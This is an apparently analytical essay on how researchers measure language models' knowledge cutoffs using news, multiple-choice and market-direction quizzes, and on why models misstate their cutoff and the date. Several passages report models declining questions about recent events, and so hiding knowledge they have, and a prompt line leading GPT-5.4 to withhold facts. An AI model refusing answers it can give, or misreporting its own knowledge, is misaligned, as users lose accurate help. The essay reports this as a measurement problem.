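The researchers suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been pre-trained on data that ended in early 2023, and that Anthropic later added a smaller amount of newer text. That would explain two drops in one model, but something the models share is a likelier cause. Of the 35 models, 13 have a changepoint in February 2023, and they come from nine companies: AI21, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and OpenAI. Even Mistral Large, released in December 2025, has a changepoint in that month. So many companies are unlikely to have ended a training stage in the same month, and Mistral is unlikely to have still been building on that stage almost three years later.

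All the models answer the same questions, and some months seem to have harder ones. Nearly every model on the leaderboard scores worse on August 2021 than on the months either side. Grok-4, for example, scores 1.77 for July, 1.36 for August and 1.79 for September, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 1.43, 0.79 and 1.39. With only about 30 questions a month, a few obscure ones can lower every model's average, which is a more likely explanation than both models' training data having a gap in the same month.

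March 2023 looks similar. Between February and March, Gemini 2.5 Flash falls from 1.46 to 0.68, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 1.71 to 1.11. Both recover most of the way by May. A batch of hard questions in March would make PELT more likely to put a changepoint just before that month, even if a model's knowledge was declining slowly.

Hard questions can't be the whole explanation, because many models' scores stay lower for the rest of the year. Claude Sonnet 4's average falls from 1.31 on events of 2022 to 1.03 on events of 2023, and Mistral Medium 3's falls from 1.34 to 1.03. If the questions had become permanently harder, every model's score should have fallen, yet GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 score almost the same in both years. These three may have so much knowledge that harder questions barely affect them, but that wouldn't explain the steady scores of DeepSeek-V3.1, which averages only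 1.15 in 2022 and 1.16 in 2023.

Many models, then, probably do know less about 2023 than about 2022. The public web collections that developers use may hold less news from 2023, because of reporting lag or because more publishers had begun to block crawlers. Developers who bought or collected their own recent text would have avoided the problem. No one outside these companies can check this explanation, but it would account for a drop across many models even if they were trained on different schedules.

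The recovery in Claude Sonnet 4's scores during 2024 is much stronger evidence that its training text came in two batches than the February 2023 changepoint the researchers cite. Its scores fall to 0.54 in April 2024, then climb to 1.21 in November before collapsing in January 2025. GPT-5's cutoff is too early for a full comparison, but Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 have no such trough, so the questions didn't cause it. Reporting lag doesn't explain the pattern either, because it should make scores lower for November than for April. A late addition of recent text would produce this pattern.

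### Refusals that hide knowledge

A quiz that accepts "I don't know" measures a mixture of a model's knowledge and its tendency to decline questions. Post-training can teach a model to decline questions about events after some date, even if its training data covered them. Many of the questions include the date, which makes this easy. If asked who was shot outside a New York hotel on December 4, 2024, a model could decline because of the year alone, regardless of what it knows about the shooting.

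Claude Sonnet 4 refuses 28.7% of questions about events before February 2023 and 46.8% of those about events between then and December 2024. If refusals score zero, its average score on the questions it answers is 1.75 in both periods (1.25 / 0.713 and 0.93 / 0.532), so the entire February 2023 drop comes from the model answering less often.

That result could mean that the model knows fewer facts about 2023 and 2024 and, as instructed, declines the questions it can't answer. It could also mean that the model knows just as much but has become more cautious about recent dates. Scores and refusal rates don't show which explanation is right.

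The cutoff is easier to locate for gpt-oss-120b because it refuses only 32.2% of questions about events after September 2023. Its average score on the questions it answers falls from about 0.77 before that date to 0.28 after it, so it does lack knowledge of later events. Answering without knowing is worse for users, but it lets researchers better measure where the model's knowledge ends.

The researchers also compared two versions of one model. Mistral Small 3.2 refused nearly every question about 2025 and got the 15 it answered wrong. PLLuM, which other developers made by training a Mistral model further, answered far more freely and got a full score on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. PELT can find the drop in either case, but a model's score after its cutoff depends on how readily it answers as well as on its knowledge.

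### Guesses, grading errors and small models

PLLuM's 20 full scores, 7.9% of the total, came from lucky guesses and grading mistakes. Even careful selection lets some guessable questions through. One asks which of two tennis players won a US Open semi-final, and a model that knows nothing about the match will be right half the time. The correct answer to another is that the boxer George Foreman died on March 21, 2025. The researchers warn that the grader might give a model credit for saying Foreman is still alive, because that answer sounds reasonable.

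Errors of this kind raise scores after the cutoff slightly above zero. They would move the changepoint much only if they clustered just after the cutoff, and there is no obvious reason they would. They are a bigger problem when trying to show that a model knows a few facts from beyond its stated cutoff, since a handful of correct answers could be luck.

A small model's effective cutoff can be earlier than a larger model's even if both trained on the same text. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B have the same stated cutoff, but the 8B model's only changepoint is in March 2023, six months before the 70B model's last one. Gemma 3 4B's changepoint comes four months before Gemma 3 27B's. A small model probably needs to read about an event more often before it learns it, so it learns less from the thin coverage of the final months. Some small models score too low for the method to work. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B averages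 0.04 over the whole quiz, and PELT finds no drop in its scores.

### Multiple-choice questions and the Claude Opus 5 anomaly

Multiple-choice questions make refusal less of a problem, because a model has to pick an answer. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, took daily events from Wikipedia pages such as "2025 in the United States" and asked models which of eight events had happened on a given day. Random guessing gives an error rate of 87.5%. As the questions move past the end of a model's knowledge, its error rate rises towards that level.

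The climb is gradual, partly because of reporting lag and partly because a model can sometimes guess events that come soon after its data ends, such as the next step in a court case. Shankar therefore estimates the cutoff as the midpoint of the climb, which for GPT-5.4 matches OpenAI's stated date. When the change is spread over a long period, the estimate depends more on the rule used. On GPT-5's monthly news scores, a midpoint would fall in July or August 2024, between PELT's two changepoints. The method also needs a model that does well on older events. GPT-5.6 Luna, which Shankar tested at a low reasoning setting, makes so many errors throughout that its curve seems to show knowledge of the future.

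Most models' estimates are close to their stated cutoffs, but Claude Opus 5's is not. Anthropic's system card, dated July 24, 2026, gives its knowledge cutoff as May 2026. In the quiz, however, Opus 5 seems to do no better than earlier Claude models with a cutoff of January 2026, which include Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, according to Anthropic's help page. Shankar varied the types of question to see whether they were responsible and also asked about versions of software packages, but the estimated cutoff did not change.

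Shankar's estimate for the GPT-5.6 family is late February 2026, so the quiz must contain questions from early 2026 that some models can answer. A shortage of questions about 2026 is therefore unlikely to explain this result. Reporting lag might hide most of what Opus 5 learned about April and May, but Opus 5 should still do better than the older models on questions about January, February and March.

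Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It describes a mixture of datasets with different cutoff dates, some of which Anthropic was still collecting in July 2026, the month of the release. The text includes prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning as well as web pages. Anthropic may have reused its previous pre-trained model or pre-training text and added newer material only in later stages. May 2026 would then apply to only some of the newest data, like the later of the two dates for NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Anthropic may also have published the wrong date, as it seems to have done for Sonnet 4.6. The finding comes from one person's quiz, and only Anthropic has the records that would explain it.

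Shankar also speculates about training runs. Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards have similar curves, with midpoints around late December 2025, so they may all come from one pre-training run. The GPT-5.6 models share a later midpoint, which may mean that OpenAI pre-trained them separately from GPT-5.5. The post is right to label these ideas as speculation, because two separate runs on the same text would give the same curve, and a single pre-trained model could give two different curves if its developer later added recent text to one version. Shankar also assumes that pre-training ends soon after the data does, which a quiz about events can't test.

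### Recalling which way the market moved

A third quiz asks about finance instead of news. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) studies models that analyze past economic decisions and may be drawing on memories of what happened next. One part of the test gives a model nothing but the name of a month between January 2005 and June 2026 and asks which way the market went. Jia repeats the question 20 times for each month and records how often the model recalls an outcome, right or wrong. Jia takes the cutoff to be the last month for which the model does so in more than 10% of replies.

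This rule would give a meaningless cutoff for a model that always guesses, since it would never stop answering. Jia therefore checks whether the outcomes a model recalls are correct. The three smallest Llama models are right 43% to 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, so Jia gives them no cutoff. The other 12 models pass, with cutoffs from December 2023 to October 2025. Seven of them have a stated cutoff for comparison.

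| Model | Stated cutoff | Last month of recall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | May 2024 | 8 months early |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | June 2024 | 7 months early |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | June 2025 | 6 months early |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | October 2024 | 4 months early |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | October 2025 | 3 months early |
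| Llama 3.1 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | none |
| GPT-5.4-mini | August 2025 | September 2025 | 1 month late |

For the two Claude models, Jia uses the reliable knowledge cutoff, and the measured cutoff is even earlier. The estimates are fairly stable. Changing the 10% threshold to any value between 5% and 20% moves nine of the 12 cutoffs by at most a month, although it moves Kimi K2.6's by up to nine months. Changing the randomness of the model's replies moved one cutoff by four months.

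The check on guessing is less strict than it looks because stocks rise in more months than they fall, so a model that always said "up" could be right well over half the time. GPT-5.5 gets the direction right for every month it recalls, which is convincing evidence that it isn't guessing. Llama 3.1 70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 are right 68% and 69% of the time, which is much less convincing.

These cutoffs matter to anyone who tests models on recent months, assuming the models can't have seen them. Jia also showed models economic data with the dates removed and asked them to identify the month. Of the 16 months after the assumed cutoff for which one model gave a usable answer, it dated 11 (69%) correctly. But it could still remember more than half of the months in that period. For months after its own measured cutoff, it got only 3 out of 8 right.

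Llama 3.1 70B's perfect match with its stated cutoff calls for some caution, because on the news quiz the model shows almost no knowledge of events after September 2023. Its knowledge of market movements may extend later than its knowledge of other news. Or, if Jia's runs used Meta's standard template, the model may have stopped answering at December 2023 because the prompt gave that date as its cutoff.

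Gemini 2.5 Flash's results raise a similar doubt. Both quizzes put its cutoff in June 2024, seven months before the stated one, but the agreement between these independent measurements may be weaker evidence than it seems because both allow the model to decline. Its news score is 0.57 for June 2024 and zero for July, and it refuses 99% of the questions after its last changepoint. Reporting lag should make knowledge fade over several months, as it does in GPT-5. Such a sudden stop looks more like a learned habit of declining questions about events after a certain date. A quiz like Shankar's, in which the model has to choose an answer, could show whether Gemini 2.5 Flash knows anything about the second half of 2024.

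## How a model could work out its cutoff and today's date

If the prompt gives no clues to today's date, a model can still make a reasonable estimate from what it learned in training. It would have to find where its knowledge of events thins out and then make three corrections, all of which move the date later.

### Three corrections

To find the starting point, the model could try to recall unplanned events, such as deaths, disasters and resignations, from each recent month. Planned events are poor evidence, because people write about a World Cup years ahead. Suppose the model recalls plenty from early 2025, but its knowledge seems to thin out in May.

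The first correction is for reporting lag, which leaves the last months before a cutoff with less coverage than earlier months. If coverage falls to half its normal level about eight months before the data ends, a model whose knowledge falls to half its normal level in May 2025 can infer a cutoff near January 2026. A single clear memory can also help, because a model that remembers a surprise resignation in November 2025 can rule out any earlier cutoff.

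The second correction is for the time the developer takes to finish training the model, test it and release it. If this takes five months, a model whose data ends in January 2026 comes out in June. The third correction is for the time since release. If people use the model evenly over the following twelve months, the average conversation takes place six months after release, in December 2026.

expected present = month where knowledge thins + lag + gap to release + average time since release

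= May 2025 + 8 months + 5 months + 6 months = December 2026

Without any of these corrections, a model would answer May 2025 and be about nineteen months behind. Even if it knew its exact cutoff, January 2026, it would still be eleven months behind if it took that for the present.

The second half of this example closely matches a real model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* gives a training data cutoff of January 2026, a release date of June 9, 2026, and a promise not to retire the model before June 9, 2027. The midpoint of that guaranteed year is December 9, 2026.

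The eight-month lag is the least certain number. Anthropic also gives January 2026 as Fable 5's reliable knowledge cutoff, which implies no lag. If the lag were two months, knowledge that thins out in May 2025 would imply a cutoff in July 2025 and an expected present of June 2026, six months earlier than in the example.

### Gaps between cutoff and release

The gap between cutoff and release is easier to check, because many developers publish both dates. Jozefiak (2026), in *How Stale Is Your AI?*, checked developers' own pages for 20 models current in September 2026 and found a published cutoff for ten. In the table, a cutoff given only as a month counts as the end of that month, and the last column adds each model's gap to the example's January 2026 cutoff.

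| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap in months | Expected present if data ends in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 24, 2026 | 2 | September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 | September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 4 | November 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 16, 2026 | July 9, 2026 | 5 | December 2026 |
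| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | June 30, 2026 | 5 | December 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | February 1, 2026 | August 12, 2026 | 6 | January 2027 |
| Llama 4 | August 2024 | April 5, 2025 | 7 | February 2027 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 13 | August 2027 |

Five months is a good default, since the gap for all ten models with a published cutoff averages 5.1 months, with a median just under five. But a model that assumed five months when its real gap was thirteen would place itself eight months too early.

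Gemini 3.1 Pro has such a long gap because Google built it on an older model. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* describes it as based on Gemini 3 Pro, whose knowledge cutoff is January 2025, according to a training-data summary from Google (2026). A decimal point in a version number is not a reliable sign that a model has inherited old data. For example, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that GPT-5.2 is not a modification of any earlier model.

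Developers can also release several models with the same cutoff, so the gap between cutoff and release grows with each one. Anthropic apparently gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. According to the Transparency Hub, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 came out in September and Haiku 5.5 in October.

The gap also depends on the choice of cutoff. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives a reliable knowledge cutoff of February 2025, a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a release date of October 15, 2025. The gap to release is two and a half months from the training data cutoff and seven and a half from the reliable knowledge cutoff. A model that has already corrected for reporting lag should add the shorter gap, because the longer one would count the lag twice. For Haiku 4.5, February 2025 plus five months of lag, two and a half months to release and six months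 of use gives mid-April 2026.

### Time since release

Assuming twelve months of even use is a simplification, because many models last longer. A year is often the guaranteed minimum. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promises availability until at least September 1, 2027, a year after release, and in *GPT-6 Astra*, AWS makes the same commitment for OpenAI's model on Amazon's cloud service. Llama 4 was still on Jozefiak's list of current models 17 months after its release, and no one can withdraw downloaded copies of an open-weight model. If use were spread evenly over two years, the average time since release would be twelve months, and the expected present date in the example would move to June 2027.

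However, many users switch when a newer model appears. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5 and now labels Fable 5 a legacy model. Suppose half of a model's use falls in its first three months and the other half is spread evenly over the next nine. The average conversation then takes place 4.5 months after release (the average of 1.5 and 7.5), six weeks earlier than if use were spread evenly over the whole year.

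This correction also assumes that the model is in deployment. During training or pre-release testing, the true date in the example would be before June 2026, so a model that can't tell testing from deployment should assign some probability to the months before release.

### Dating the training run

A model can't infer when its training ended from where its data ends. It needs evidence from material added late in training, and some developers now disclose when they collected that material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU's AI Act, states that web crawling ended in about May 2026 and that the company collected some data "no later than 6 August 2026". OpenAI's documentation page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives a knowledge cutoff of April 30. If some of the data dates from early August, OpenAI was still training the model then, more than three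 months after the stated cutoff and four weeks before release.

Claude Opus 5 similarly has a stated cutoff of May 2026, but Anthropic reports that its web crawling for the model continued into July, the month of release. By contrast, OpenAI's last collection date for GPT-5.2 is August 2025, more than three months before the model's release on December 11. The newest item in a model's data can therefore predate the model's release by weeks or months.

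These disclosures are vague. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* criticizes the phrase "some data was collected up to [date]" as ambiguous. OpenAI's "no later than" is also ambiguous because it gives only a latest possible date and doesn't say what kind of data it applies to.

The latest training material may contain clues to a model's training period, which the model can't learn from a summary that its developer publishes around release day. Anthropic's summary for Opus 5 mentions chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and possibly data from employees' use of internal models. Coding sessions often include dates in error logs and file histories. A few sessions from July 2026 would be good evidence that training had reached July, even if the model knew almost no news from that month.

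References to sibling models could also help. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 came out on July 9, 2026, after Astra's stated cutoff, so if any of the synthetic text names it, Astra could infer that its training ran into the middle of 2026. That inference isn't conclusive, because OpenAI could have used GPT-5.6 internally before releasing it. The content of the text could also mislead Astra, since GPT-5.6's knowledge ends in February 2026.

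A mention of a sibling model in the system prompt is evidence about the present date. The prompt for Claude Opus 5, which Willison quotes, describes the June 2026 suspension of access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as happening after Opus 5's training data ended. This implies that the present is June 2026 or later, but it doesn't show when Opus 5's training finished.

A model that knows when its predecessor came out can estimate its own release date if it also knows how far apart the developer's releases usually are. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6. The model could infer that it was released a few months after its predecessor and that most of its late training happened in between. In the worked example, the training period would run until roughly May 2026. Its start is harder to infer, because a developer can begin pre-training while still collecting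 newer text for the later stages.

No published study seems to have asked models to date their own training runs. In the nearest work, van Adrichem and colleagues study which year models treat as current. In *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, an informal test from May 2026, sphelps asked chatbots to infer what they could about their situation from a single conversation. GPT-5.5 gave the correct date and rated its confidence at about 99% or more, but the date was in a developer message at the start of the conversation. A proper test would remove that message, ask in which months the model's pre-training and post-training took place, and compare the answers with the developers' disclosures.

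### What makes the inference difficult

A model has no reliable record of when the text it learned from was written. Most web pages in the training data have no usable date, and developers usually shuffle the text, so the model doesn't train on text from 2024 before text from 2025. It may have learned both the first official estimate of a quarter's economic growth and a later revision without retaining which came first. To find where its knowledge thins out, it has to rely on dates mentioned in the text and on its estimate of how much it knows about each month.

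Text about earlier models makes a model's estimate of its own cutoff earlier, because the cutoffs it mentions belong to those models. Synthetic text from a predecessor may also repeat the predecessor's cutoff. If a model adopts one of these dates as its own, all three corrections start from the wrong date. A model with data to January 2026 that took its cutoff to be January 2025 would add five months and six months correctly but arrive at December 2025, a year too early.

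The corrections have the same problem, because a model can learn typical gaps only from models released before its data ended. Training data that stops in January 2026 could include Llama 4's seven-month gap, but not the two-month gaps of Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. If developers are getting faster, a model trained on that data will tend to guess a release date for itself that is too late.

### Estimates and refusals

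A model could skip this reasoning and answer "I don't know" when someone asks for the date. That answer is true and better than confidently stating the wrong year, but it leaves out nearly everything the model could have worked out. In the example, the model could infer that the year is probably 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly not 2025.

A calibrated estimate comes with a range that is as wide as the evidence requires. Even use over twelve months has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of about 3.5 months. The gaps of the ten models on Jozefiak's list have one of about three months. Suppose the lag is uncertain by another three. If the three errors are independent, their combined standard deviation is

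√(3.5² + 3² + 3²) ≈ 5.5 months

For a roughly bell-shaped distribution, an 80% range extends about 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the mean, which is seven months here. The model could therefore answer "probably around December 2026, and most likely between May 2026 and July 2027". If it had to name a single year, it should choose 2026, which is slightly more likely than 2027.

The best argument for refusing is that the date is easy to get. A user can check a phone, and an operator can put the date in the prompt. A model helping someone with a tax deadline should look up the date or ask for it, because a range of fourteen months is too wide to be useful. But users often need an answer that depends on the date without asking for the date itself, and most date-dependent questions are of this kind. Someone born in August 2008 might ask whether they are old enough to vote in an American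 election. A model that assumes it is May 2025 will calculate an age of 16 and say no. With the estimate above, it would conclude that the person has probably turned 18. A model that has learned only to decline questions about the date still has to use some date in the calculation, and it may well use the one its training text suggests.

*LLMLagBench* describes a more serious case, in which a model answered a question about exposure regulations with less protective limits, without warning that its information might be outdated. The paper points out that search access doesn't solve this, because a model may not recognize that a question is time-sensitive. A model that expects to be about a year past its cutoff has a reason to check whether a regulation has changed.

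Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains the instructions the company gives that model in its apps. They state that its reliable knowledge cutoff is the end of June 2026 and tell it to answer as a highly informed person from that month would when talking to someone from the current date. When asked who holds an office, the model should give its latest information, say that it may be outdated and suggest a web search. If a user mentions an event after the cutoff that the model can't check, the model should neither confirm nor deny it.

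This is sensible advice for a model that knows both dates, and the prompt supplies both. The instructions don't explain how to estimate the date when it is missing, which can happen when another company uses the model through the API. The model would then have to make the three corrections itself, and researchers could grade its ranges as they grade a forecaster's. Over many models and dates, the true date should fall inside the 80% range about 80% of the time.

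## What models say when asked for their cutoff or the date

*Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine et al., 2024) introduced the Situational Awareness Dataset, which includes questions about cutoffs and dates among many others about what a model knows of itself. *LLMLagBench* has the fullest comparison of answers about cutoffs, in a table that lists the self-reported cutoffs of 35 models beside the dates their developers give. Nearly every answer is a single date, and most are too early.

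### How far off the answers are

The table lists the self-reported and stated cutoffs for 23 models. The error is the self-reported cutoff minus the stated one, in months, so a negative error means the self-reported cutoff is too early. A year given without a month counts as December of that year, which keeps the error as small as possible.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Self-reported cutoff | Error in months |
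|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, gpt-oss-20b | July 2024 | September 2021 | −34 |
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | October 2021 | −24 |
| Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku | August 2023 | 2021 | −20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | −19 |
| Command R+ | July 2024 | January 2023 | −18 |
| Grok-3, Grok-4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | −13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | −9 |
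| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | −9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | September 2021 or 2023 | −33 or −6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | −6 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | −3 |
| Jamba Large 1.7 | March or August 2024 | February 2024 | −1 or −6 |
| Command A | July 2024 | June 2024 | −1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | 0 |
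| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | August 2024 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | 0 |

Six answers match the developer's date exactly, and the rest are up to 34 months early. The median error is nine months early, however one reads the two ambiguous rows. Grok-4's error is 12 or 13 months, because the paper's text gives its answer as November 2023 and the table gives it as October.

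Some of the stated dates are doubtful. OpenAI's *gpt oss* model card gives a cutoff of June 2024, which reduces the largest error to 33 months. The July 2025 date for Kimi K2 comes from a third-party site, and Moonshot released the first version of K2 that month. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (Yesilyurt, 2026) instead lists December 2024, taken from the model directory OpenRouter. That date fits the quiz better, since K2's scores drop in January 2025. If December 2024 is right, K2's answer is four months late, so the table does contain one model that overestimates its cutoff.

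Cohere's Command R+ gives its cutoff as January 2023, which may be more accurate than the cutoff in its documentation. The documented cutoff is only a month before the release date in the table, and the model's quiz scores fall from 1.07 for December 2022 to 0.25 for March 2023.

The quiz provides a second way to grade the answers. It shows at least one drop in the scores of 34 of the 35 models. Of these, 20 give a cutoff earlier than the month of their last drop, four give the same month and ten give a later one. The median answer is about seven months early. An answer later than the last drop is not necessarily wrong, because a model's knowledge usually thins out before its data ends. Four of the ten late answers come from the four Llama models, whose self-reported cutoffs match Meta's dates exactly and are three to nine months later than the last drop in their scores.

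Guessing the same date for every model would be about as accurate as asking each one. The most common answer among the 35 models is October 2023. Using that date for all 23 models in the table above gives a median error of nine months in either direction, the same as for the models' own answers. The average error is 8.6 months, compared with 10.4 for the models' answers. The guess benefits from hindsight, since the date comes from the same table. Even so, a user gains little by asking a particular model for its cutoff.

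Newer evidence is sparse. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* reports answers from four models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B again give their stated cutoffs. GPT-5 gives October 2024, one month after its stated cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which has no stated cutoff, gives July 2024. The public leaderboard for *LLMLagBench* lists no self-reported cutoff for Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, and no published test seems to cover the models of late 2026.

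### Answers copied from the prompt

The Llama models may have achieved perfect scores by copying the cutoff date from their prompts. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the documentation for Llama 3.1 and 3.2, shows that the standard text before a conversation includes the line "Cutting Knowledge Date: December 2023". Llama 3.3 70B presumably uses the same format, since the page presents it as a replacement for the 3.1 model of the same size.

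*LLMLagBench* doesn't describe how its researchers asked for the cutoff or what text came before the question, so it is unclear whether the Llama models' prompts included the line. Either way, the answers look copied or memorized, because all three models give December even though the 8B model's knowledge drops off in March 2023 and the two 70B models' in September.

Other developers also put a cutoff in the template that formats a conversation. *The Date You Didn't Set* lists October 1, 2023 for Mistral Small, April 2024 for IBM's Granite 3.3, June 2024 for gpt-oss and June 2025 for Hugging Face's SmolLM3. For Mistral and Granite, the cutoff is part of a default system prompt and disappears when an application's developer supplies a different one. The model then has to produce its cutoff from its weights instead of copying it from the prompt.

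Both gpt-oss models answered September 2021, which is odd because their template contains the right month. Either the researchers' setup left the template out, or the models did not use it. Repeating the question once and recording the full prompt would show which happened.

A wrong date in the prompt can also make a model's answer wrong. A post by dmarkin on OpenAI's developer forum, *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, reports that GPT-5.4 gives its cutoff as June 2024 and cites its system prompt as the source. Another poster reproduced the problem. OpenAI's documentation gives the cutoff as August 31, 2025, 14 months later. OpenAI adds this system prompt text to API requests, so developers can get the wrong answer even if they haven't written a date in their prompts.

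GPT-5.4's knowledge extends past June 2024. A third poster got news from it up to June 2025 without a web search, and Shankar's quiz puts its cutoff close to the documented one. But dmarkin found that the model would not confirm facts after June 2024. So an incorrect line in the prompt can make a model withhold knowledge as well as misreport its cutoff. The gpt-oss template also contains the June 2024 date, so OpenAI may have reused an old line.

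The same practice makes GPT-5's nearly correct answer hard to interpret. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* tested GPT-5 through an API. If OpenAI inserted a cutoff there too, the model may have copied "October 2024" from the inserted text.

These cases also weaken some published lists of cutoffs. Yesilyurt counts cutoff dates in developers' system prompts and templates as official evidence, equal to documentation, and relies on them for Alibaba's recent Qwen models and for MiniMax M3. For Qwen3.7 Max, which Alibaba released in May 2026, the prompt narrows the cutoff only to 2026. GPT-5.4's prompt shows that a cutoff date can be more than a year out of date even when the developer wrote it.

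### Answers that come from training

If the prompt doesn't state a cutoff, a model asked for one has to answer from its weights. It might repeat an answer learned in post-training or a date from training text about an earlier model, or it might infer the cutoff from the events it learned about.

A developer can teach a model the answer directly by training it on examples in which the assistant states its cutoff. This would explain why models with nearly the same knowledge give very different answers. On the quiz, three DeepSeek models (V3-0324, V3.1 and R1-0528) all lose their knowledge in July 2024, but they report cutoffs of September 2023, October 2023 and July 2024 respectively. Mistral Medium 3 and Mistral Medium 3.1 also lose their knowledge in July 2024, but the first answers December 2023 and the second November 2024. The models' knowledge of the news can't explain these differences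 of ten and eleven months, and the most likely cause is post-training.

Post-training can also teach a model the wrong date. Both sizes of Gemma 3 give their cutoff as November 9, 2023, although the larger model's knowledge extends four months later than the smaller one's. They would be unlikely to arrive at the same day if each had inferred its cutoff separately. They more likely learned it from the same text, perhaps sample conversations written by an earlier model. Google states a cutoff of August 2024, so the date is wrong even if Google taught it deliberately.

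Some developers may not teach their models a cutoff date. Yesilyurt reports that Qwen's maintainers call the models' self-reported cutoffs unreliable because they don't train the models to identify themselves. This is a secondhand account on a search-marketing site, but it is plausible.

The wrong answers tend to match other models' cutoffs. OpenAI's stated cutoff for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, is September 2021. Both gpt-oss models give that month, as do OpenChat 3.5 and, in one of its two answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The quiz shows that all four have knowledge of later events. OpenAI's stated cutoff for GPT-4o is October 2023, and Grok-3, Grok-4, DeepSeek-V3.1, Amazon's Nova Pro and Mistral's Ministral 8B all give that month. Ministral's answer has another possible explanation, because Mistral uses October 2023 in the template for Mistral Small. The other four models come from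 three companies with no obvious reason to teach their models the wrong date.

By the time developers collected data for these models, the web contained a lot of text about ChatGPT's cutoff, including conversations in which ChatGPT stated it. A model trained on thousands of repetitions of "my knowledge ends in September 2021" could easily give the same answer when asked for its own cutoff. This explanation is inferred from the pattern of dates, since nobody has traced one of these answers to particular training documents.

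gpt-oss-120b reports a cutoff of September 2021. *LLMLagBench* suggests that this answer could come from very cautious post-training or from the model's failure to assess itself. Caution doesn't fit the model's other behavior, because it refuses only 5.9% of questions about events before September 2023, a period that includes two years after its reported cutoff. A model trained to be careful about recent events should refuse far more.

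Research has found that models also rely on what is generally true of AI models when they report other things about themselves. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions of their own behavior with what they actually do. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better (+0.35) than its own answers did (+0.24). Each model's answers fit its own behavior only slightly better than they fit other models' behavior (by 0.02). Larger models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but no better at identifying what was distinctive about themselves. The study doesn't test dates, but a model that answers with GPT-4o's cutoff is making the same kind of mistake.

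Inference from remembered events is the only one of these routes that requires a model to examine its own knowledge. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, may have taken this route. Its self-reported cutoff is the month in which its quiz scores drop, and it would arrive at this answer if it recalled events from several months and noticed where they stopped. But DeepSeek could also have taught it the date, and a single correct answer is consistent with both explanations.

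Inferring its cutoff from the facts it knows would be hard even for a model that tried. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked four versions of OLMo2 about 18 recurring facts whose correct answers change over time. Some answers were current as of the models' 2023 cutoff and others were years old, so a model that dated itself from only one or two such facts could guess a cutoff well before its real one.

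These explanations can be hard to separate. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, names April 2024. That is the stated cutoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which people had written about before Sonnet 4's data ended. It is also the month when Sonnet 4's quiz scores are lowest, before they recover later in the year. The date could have come from text about the earlier model, or Sonnet 4 could have mistaken its thin knowledge around April for the end of its data.

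Both mistakes produce dates that are too early, which may be why almost all the errors in the table are in that direction. A wrong date in a prompt or in post-training examples could be early or late, but one left over from an older model will also be too early.

### Telling the sources apart

Three experiments would distinguish most of these explanations. The first is to edit the cutoff in the prompt. If a Llama model with "December 2021" in its prompt answers December 2021, it is copying the prompt. The other two require removing the cutoff line, so that the answer has to come from the weights.

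One experiment compares an assistant with its base model. A researcher can give the base model the beginning of an interview with an AI system and let it complete the sentence about its cutoff. In the other experiment, the researcher trains the model further on news from after its cutoff, as Öncel and colleagues did with six open models, and asks for the cutoff before and after. The researcher would have to filter out every page that mentions a language model's cutoff, because new crawls also contain new text about models.

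| Source of the answer | Edit the cutoff in the prompt | Compare with the base model | Train on later news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Answer follows the edit | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Post-training examples | No change | Base model answers differently | No change |
| Text about earlier models | No change | Base model gives the same date | No change |
| Remembered events | No change | Base model may give a similar date | Answer moves later |

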